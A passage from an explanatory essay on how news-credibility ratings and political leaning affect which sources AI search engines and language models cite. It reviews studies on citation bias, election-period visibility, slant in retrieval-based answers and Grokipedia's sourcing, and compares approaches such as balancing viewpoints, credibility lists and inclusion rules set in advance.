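The raters agree much more on how outlets rank than on which ones pass a given cutoff. If a tool applied NewsGuard's cutoff of 0.60 to every set of ratings, Fox News would pass with Ad Fontes Media and fail with the other two. Common Dreams, a left-leaning site, would fail badly with the fact-checkers and pass with the other two. The fact-checkers scored 80% of their sites below 0.60, compared with 29% for Ad Fontes Media, partly because they had chosen different sites to rate.

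Agreement between raters shows that they measure something in common, but it might not be accuracy alone. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that combining ratings removes the quirks of individual raters but leaves any bias that all of them share. They also point out that ratings apply to whole outlets. A rating can therefore be wrong for a particular article, such as a sound Associated Press article reprinted on a low-rated site or a poor article on a high-rated one.

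### The charge of political bias

The ratings matter more now that AI companies can buy them. NewsGuard announced in February 2023 that it would license its data to AI developers in machine-readable form. In *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models*, an article in the conservative *Washington Free Beacon*, Sibarium (2026) accuses NewsGuard of rating Chinese propaganda as more reliable than many American news sources.

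The dispute has reached the courts. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US regulator, has been investigating alleged advertising boycotts of conservative websites. NewsGuard sued in February 2026, calling the investigation retaliation for its speech (Bloomberg Government, *NewsGuard Sues FTC Over Probe Into Alleged Advertising Boycotts*, 2026). It later told an appeals court that the investigation stems from a belief that its ratings are unfair to conservative sites (MLex, *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe*, 2026). The FTC says that the investigation concerns collusion in digital advertising and that NewsGuard can't show it is retaliatory (Foretek, *FTC Blasts NewsGuard's Bid To Block Investigation*, 2026).

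NewsGuard's attorney told the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker that a judge declined to block the investigation because the company had not shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed, and Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* describes appeals judges questioning the company's lawyer about the harm it had suffered. The case is about free speech and the limits of the FTC's power, so even a final ruling may not show whether the ratings are fair.

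The comparison by Lin and colleagues provides some evidence against the charge of political bias. The fact-checkers gave the left-leaning Common Dreams and Raw Story lower scores than the right-leaning Breitbart. But a few examples can't rule out bias, and neither can agreement among raters, who might share the same bias. A points system can also produce odd results without any political motive. For example, a state-owned newspaper could earn points for correcting errors and labeling opinion while leaving out whatever its government dislikes.

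A direct test would have people check a sample of articles from left-leaning and right-leaning outlets for errors, without knowing which outlet published each one. If outlets with the same error rate received different ratings depending on their politics, the charge of political bias would be right. If they received similar ratings, a gap in average scores between left and right would reflect a gap in accuracy.

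### What AI search engines cite

*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses ratings of this kind to compare the sources that search engines return. The study ran 55,936 queries on Google, Bing and six AI engines: ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Grok, Copilot and Google's AI Mode. Most queries came from topics trending in the United States in July and August 2025, and 2,281 were controversial questions.

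The AI engines cited an average of 4.3 pages per answer, compared with 10.3 on a traditional results page. Grok cited nothing in 82% of its answers and Gemini nothing in 38%. Even so, 37% of all the sites in the study appeared only in AI answers, while 38% appeared in both AI answers and traditional results, and the rest only in traditional results.

AI engines also spread their citations slightly more evenly across sites than traditional engines do. Zhang and colleagues measured this with the Gini index, which is 0 when every site gets the same number of citations and approaches 1 when a few sites get nearly all of them. All six AI engines had a lower index than the traditional engines, but only Gemini and Grok differed significantly from both traditional engines.

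The researchers measured credibility and political leaning using Media Bias/Fact Check scores, rescaled to run from −10 to 10. Bing had the highest credibility score and Gemini the lowest, while four of the AI engines fell between Google and Bing. Every engine, including Google and Bing, leaned left on average, and 6.4% of the sites Gemini cited were far left.

These scores depend heavily on a few sites. Wikipedia accounted for 32% of all rated citations and 41% of Gemini's, and its credibility score was −0.9, slightly below the midpoint. An engine that cites Wikipedia often will therefore get a mediocre score, even if every article it cites is correct. Bing's high score came largely from its own site, bing.com, which was rated 6.3 and made up 28% of Bing's rated citations.

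Zhang and colleagues conclude that more diverse sourcing improves credibility. Gemini's results fit that conclusion, since 62% of its answers cited only one rated site, but Bing's do not, because its score came from relying heavily on one site. Zhang and colleagues are also inconsistent about their main comparison. They conclude in the main text that AI engines are no more credible than traditional ones, but in an appendix they describe AI engines as more often associated with high credibility.

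Media Bias/Fact Check rated only 9% to 29% of the cited sites, depending on the engine, because it concentrates on news outlets. Its scores are little help in judging medical journals, government pages or supplement shops.

Another problem with the neutrality measure is that it counted an answer as neutral only if the average political score of its sources was exactly zero. Only 16% of Grok's answers met that standard. An answer that cited two equally extreme sites from opposite sides would pass, while one that cited a single, very slightly left-leaning newspaper would fail.

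### Which parties appear before an election

Measuring political leaning differently gives different results. Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, counted how often results mentioned each party or politician, regardless of the site's politics. They collected results in the week before the European Parliament election of June 2024 and the week before the US presidential election that November.

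Automated browsers imitated ordinary users in five European countries and 15 US counties. They sent neutral queries, such as "who should I vote for", to Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo, and collected 4,358 first pages of results. The researchers also collected 205 answers from Copilot, which could search the web, and ChatGPT, which could not. They compared each political group's share of mentions with its standing in polls, previous election results and share of news coverage.

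In Europe, all four search engines mentioned the radical right more than any other group. On Google, its share of mentions was 30 percentage points higher than its share in the polls, 32 points higher than its share of the previous vote and 17 points higher than its share of media coverage. ChatGPT also mentioned the radical right more than polls and past results would predict, but not more than media coverage would.

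In the United States, search engines mentioned the two parties about equally, but their coverage of issues differed more. When users asked about the most important issues, 83% of the topics in Google's results mattered more to Republican voters. Excluding the economy, which mattered to nearly everyone, reduced this to 62%. The other search engines were fairly balanced, and ChatGPT mentioned issues roughly in proportion to their importance to the public.

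The count does not include tone, so a headline attacking a radical-right party adds as much to its total as one praising it. Damião and colleagues argue that visibility can influence votes even when coverage is negative. They also accept that many of the mentions may come from left-leaning sources. Their results are compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues, because a left-leaning newspaper may often write about the radical right. Anyone who claims a search tool leans left or right needs to specify whether they mean its sources or the people and topics those sources cover.

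The chatbot results are the weakest part of the study because there were only 205 answers, both chatbots refused some questions, and the models are more than two years old.

### What a leaning shows about accuracy

Neither study checked whether anything in the results was true. A political leaning in the sources can reduce accuracy if the favored outlets make more mistakes, or mistakes that all point the same way, and can raise it if those outlets are more careful than the rest. On many questions, such as the date of an election, the leaning will make no difference because left-leaning and right-leaning newspapers usually report the same answer.

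Outlets can also mislead by choosing which true facts to report. In *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models repeat that kind of slant. Each of their 1,907 questions came with one left-leaning, one center and one right-leaning news article about the same event. The researchers identified slanted facts, meaning facts that only one of the three articles contributed and could sway a reader's view. They checked which of these appeared in an answer based on all three articles.

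In a test of eight open-weight models on 500 of the questions, the models repeated 41% to 66% of the slanted facts from each side. Newer and larger models were no better overall. The models did not consistently favor one side, and most of the differences between sides could be due to chance. The labels for which facts were slanted are uncertain, because human judges agreed only moderately on them.

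Lai and colleagues then tried several ways to reduce the slant. The most drastic was to train Llama-2 7B to prefer less slanted answers. The share of its facts that were slanted fell from 7.9% to 2.6%, but its coverage of the neutral facts fell from 45% to 23%. The researchers conclude that the model became less slanted mainly by leaving out more. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that the trained model repeated a larger proportion of the slanted facts from all three sides, because a shorter answer that repeats at least as many slanted facts should have a higher share of them.

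Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that training a model to be honest and harmless will itself make it lean left. On climate change and vaccines, for example, an honest model will reject claims that are more common on the far right. A model that gave those claims equal weight would seem more neutral but be less truthful.

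The argument is strong for specific factual claims where the evidence is clear. It is much weaker for questions about values, such as how to weigh free speech against harm, because evidence alone can't settle them. It also doesn't justify judging a source by its politics instead of checking its facts. Even if one side were right more often, a filter based on politics would let in that side's errors and exclude the other side's correct claims.

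No published experiment seems to have changed only the mix of viewpoints in a corpus and compared the accuracy of the answers, which would measure the effect of viewpoint. Lai and colleagues gave their models the same mix of viewpoints every time. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) pairs liberal and conservative statements on 200 topics with neutral questions, but uses them to study political bias in the answers. *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (2026) uses about 17,000 news articles, half from each side, to test whether the political wording of a query changes which articles a retriever returns.

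Researchers could adapt these materials by choosing factual questions with known answers, some unwelcome to the left and some to the right. They would then vary the mix of documents from entirely left-leaning to entirely right-leaning, while holding constant the number of documents, their length and the share that contain the answer. Recording the model's confidence as well would show whether a one-sided corpus raises its confidence in wrong answers. A second version could let the share of documents with the answer vary naturally, because a one-sided corpus may cause errors mainly by leaving answers out.

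### Do researchers' views affect their results?

A filter that selects studies by method would still let through any bias from researchers' own views. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, looked for such bias in an earlier experiment in which 158 researchers in 71 teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programs. Before starting, the researchers reported whether they thought immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The teams produced 1,253 estimates, ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive.

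On average, pro-immigration teams estimated a slightly positive effect on support (0.014) and anti-immigration teams a slightly negative one (−0.019). That gap of 0.033 grew to 0.085 after Borjas and Breznau adjusted for factors such as the teams' academic disciplines, and was then statistically significant. The adjusted gap is like moving from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of all the estimates. Five decisions about the analysis design accounted for about two-thirds of it. Other participants, who reviewed the designs without knowing whose they were, gave lower scores to both pro- and anti-immigration teams than to moderate ones.

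In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) argue that the result depends on a coding error. The analysis adjusted separately for each category of discipline, and four teams were each alone in a category. The adjustment absorbed everything distinctive about those teams, so they could not influence the estimated effect of ideology. When Auspurg and Brüderl changed the categories so that these teams counted, the effect was no longer significant. According to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, they ran 84 versions of the analysis, and ideology had a significant effect only in the original version and two close variants.

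In their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau deny that there was a coding error, stand by their conclusions, and note that they had acknowledged the small sample. Even if the coding was correct, a result that depends on how the analysis treats four of 71 teams is too fragile to justify filtering studies by their authors' politics.

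The experiment provides much stronger evidence that reasonable-looking choices can lead to very different answers from the same data. This is a good reason for a research tool that finds one of these analyses to look for others and compare their designs. In City Journal, the researchers likewise recommend reading broadly and not relying too much on any one study.

Reading broadly would not remove a bias that most researchers shared. The same article reports that half the participants wanted looser immigration laws and fewer than one in ten wanted stricter ones.

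### When companies and governments set the rules

Companies can change which sources count by building a new reference work, as Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, did with Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by AI. *What did Elon change?* (2025) compares Grokipedia's citations with Wikipedia's, using Wikipedia editors' ratings of sources they often discuss.

| Editors' rating of the source | Share of Wikipedia's citations | Share of Grokipedia's citations |
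|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Generally unreliable | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Blacklisted | 0.04% | 0.1% |

About 5.5% of Grokipedia's articles cite at least one blacklisted source, roughly nine times the proportion on Wikipedia. The comparison favors Wikipedia, because its editors wrote the list and are supposed to follow it. Most citations in both encyclopedias are to sources outside these three groups.

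*Epistemic Substitution* (2025) avoids the first problem because it sorts sources by type. In 1,000 pairs of matching articles, Grokipedia cited proportionally fewer academic and news sources than Wikipedia. An updated version found the same pattern in 200 pairs on core topics, collected in September 2026. Grokipedia had the lower academic share in 88% of those pairs. It also cited fewer sources relative to the length of its articles.

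These comparisons show that Grokipedia relies on different sources, but not why. xAI may have wanted to rely less on the sources Wikipedia's editors prefer, or its software may cite whatever it can open, in which case it would cite fewer paywalled academic papers. The comparisons also do not show how many of Grokipedia's claims are false.

Other companies have made neutrality a goal for their models' answers. Hagendorff quotes Meta as saying that leading language models have historically leaned left, and that it wanted Llama to "articulate both sides of a contentious issue".

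An executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025 directs US federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless users have asked for them or can readily see them. The order's examples of ideology all come from the political left, so people who disagree with its politics may doubt that officials will apply it evenly.

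The order regulates answers and does not list approved sources. But a developer could try to comply by changing the sources, since that is often easier than retraining a model. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) points out that the more faithfully a model follows its retrieved documents, the more their stance is likely to carry over into its answers. A developer may therefore be able to control the stance of an answer by choosing the documents, without adding any false statements.

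### Balance, credibility lists and rules set in advance

One remedy is to give each viewpoint equal space. This suits questions about values, such as whether a city should ban bottled water, where a reader needs the best arguments on each side. But it can badly distort the evidence on factual questions, a problem journalists call false balance. If 95 sound studies find a vaccine safe and five find harm, a rule requiring equal numbers would keep all five studies that find harm and only five that find the vaccine safe. The reader would see an even split instead of 19 to 1.

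Balanced sources also do not guarantee a balanced answer. Lai and colleagues gave models one article from each side, and the models still repeated much of the slant. Two outlets with opposite politics may also have copied the same press release.

Credibility lists are cheap, fast and useful for deciding what to read first, but their low coverage is a serious limitation. A tool that accepted only sites with a Media Bias/Fact Check rating would lose at least 71% of the sites cited by each engine in Zhang and colleagues' study. A tool that rejected only low-rated sites would avoid that loss but let in every unrated supplement shop. A rating also can't show whether a particular vitamin D trial was well designed. AI tools that bought the same list would share its mistakes.

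The third remedy, which systematic reviewers use, is to write the inclusion rules before seeing the results. For factual questions it is the best of the three, because the rules select studies by features that affect their reliability. It takes more work and can still be biased, since someone who already knows the literature could set a minimum dose that excludes most of the unwelcome trials. Having people with opposing expectations agree on the rules would make this harder.

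A tool can combine these approaches by using a credibility list to decide what to read first, applying rules about method to decide which studies count, and balancing viewpoints only where the dispute is about values. It should also report what it excluded and repeat the analysis with each filter removed in turn. In the example of the 100 studies, a user would then see that 75% of the accepted studies found an effect, compared with 50% of all 100, and could ask why the filter rejected 35 of the 50 studies that found none.
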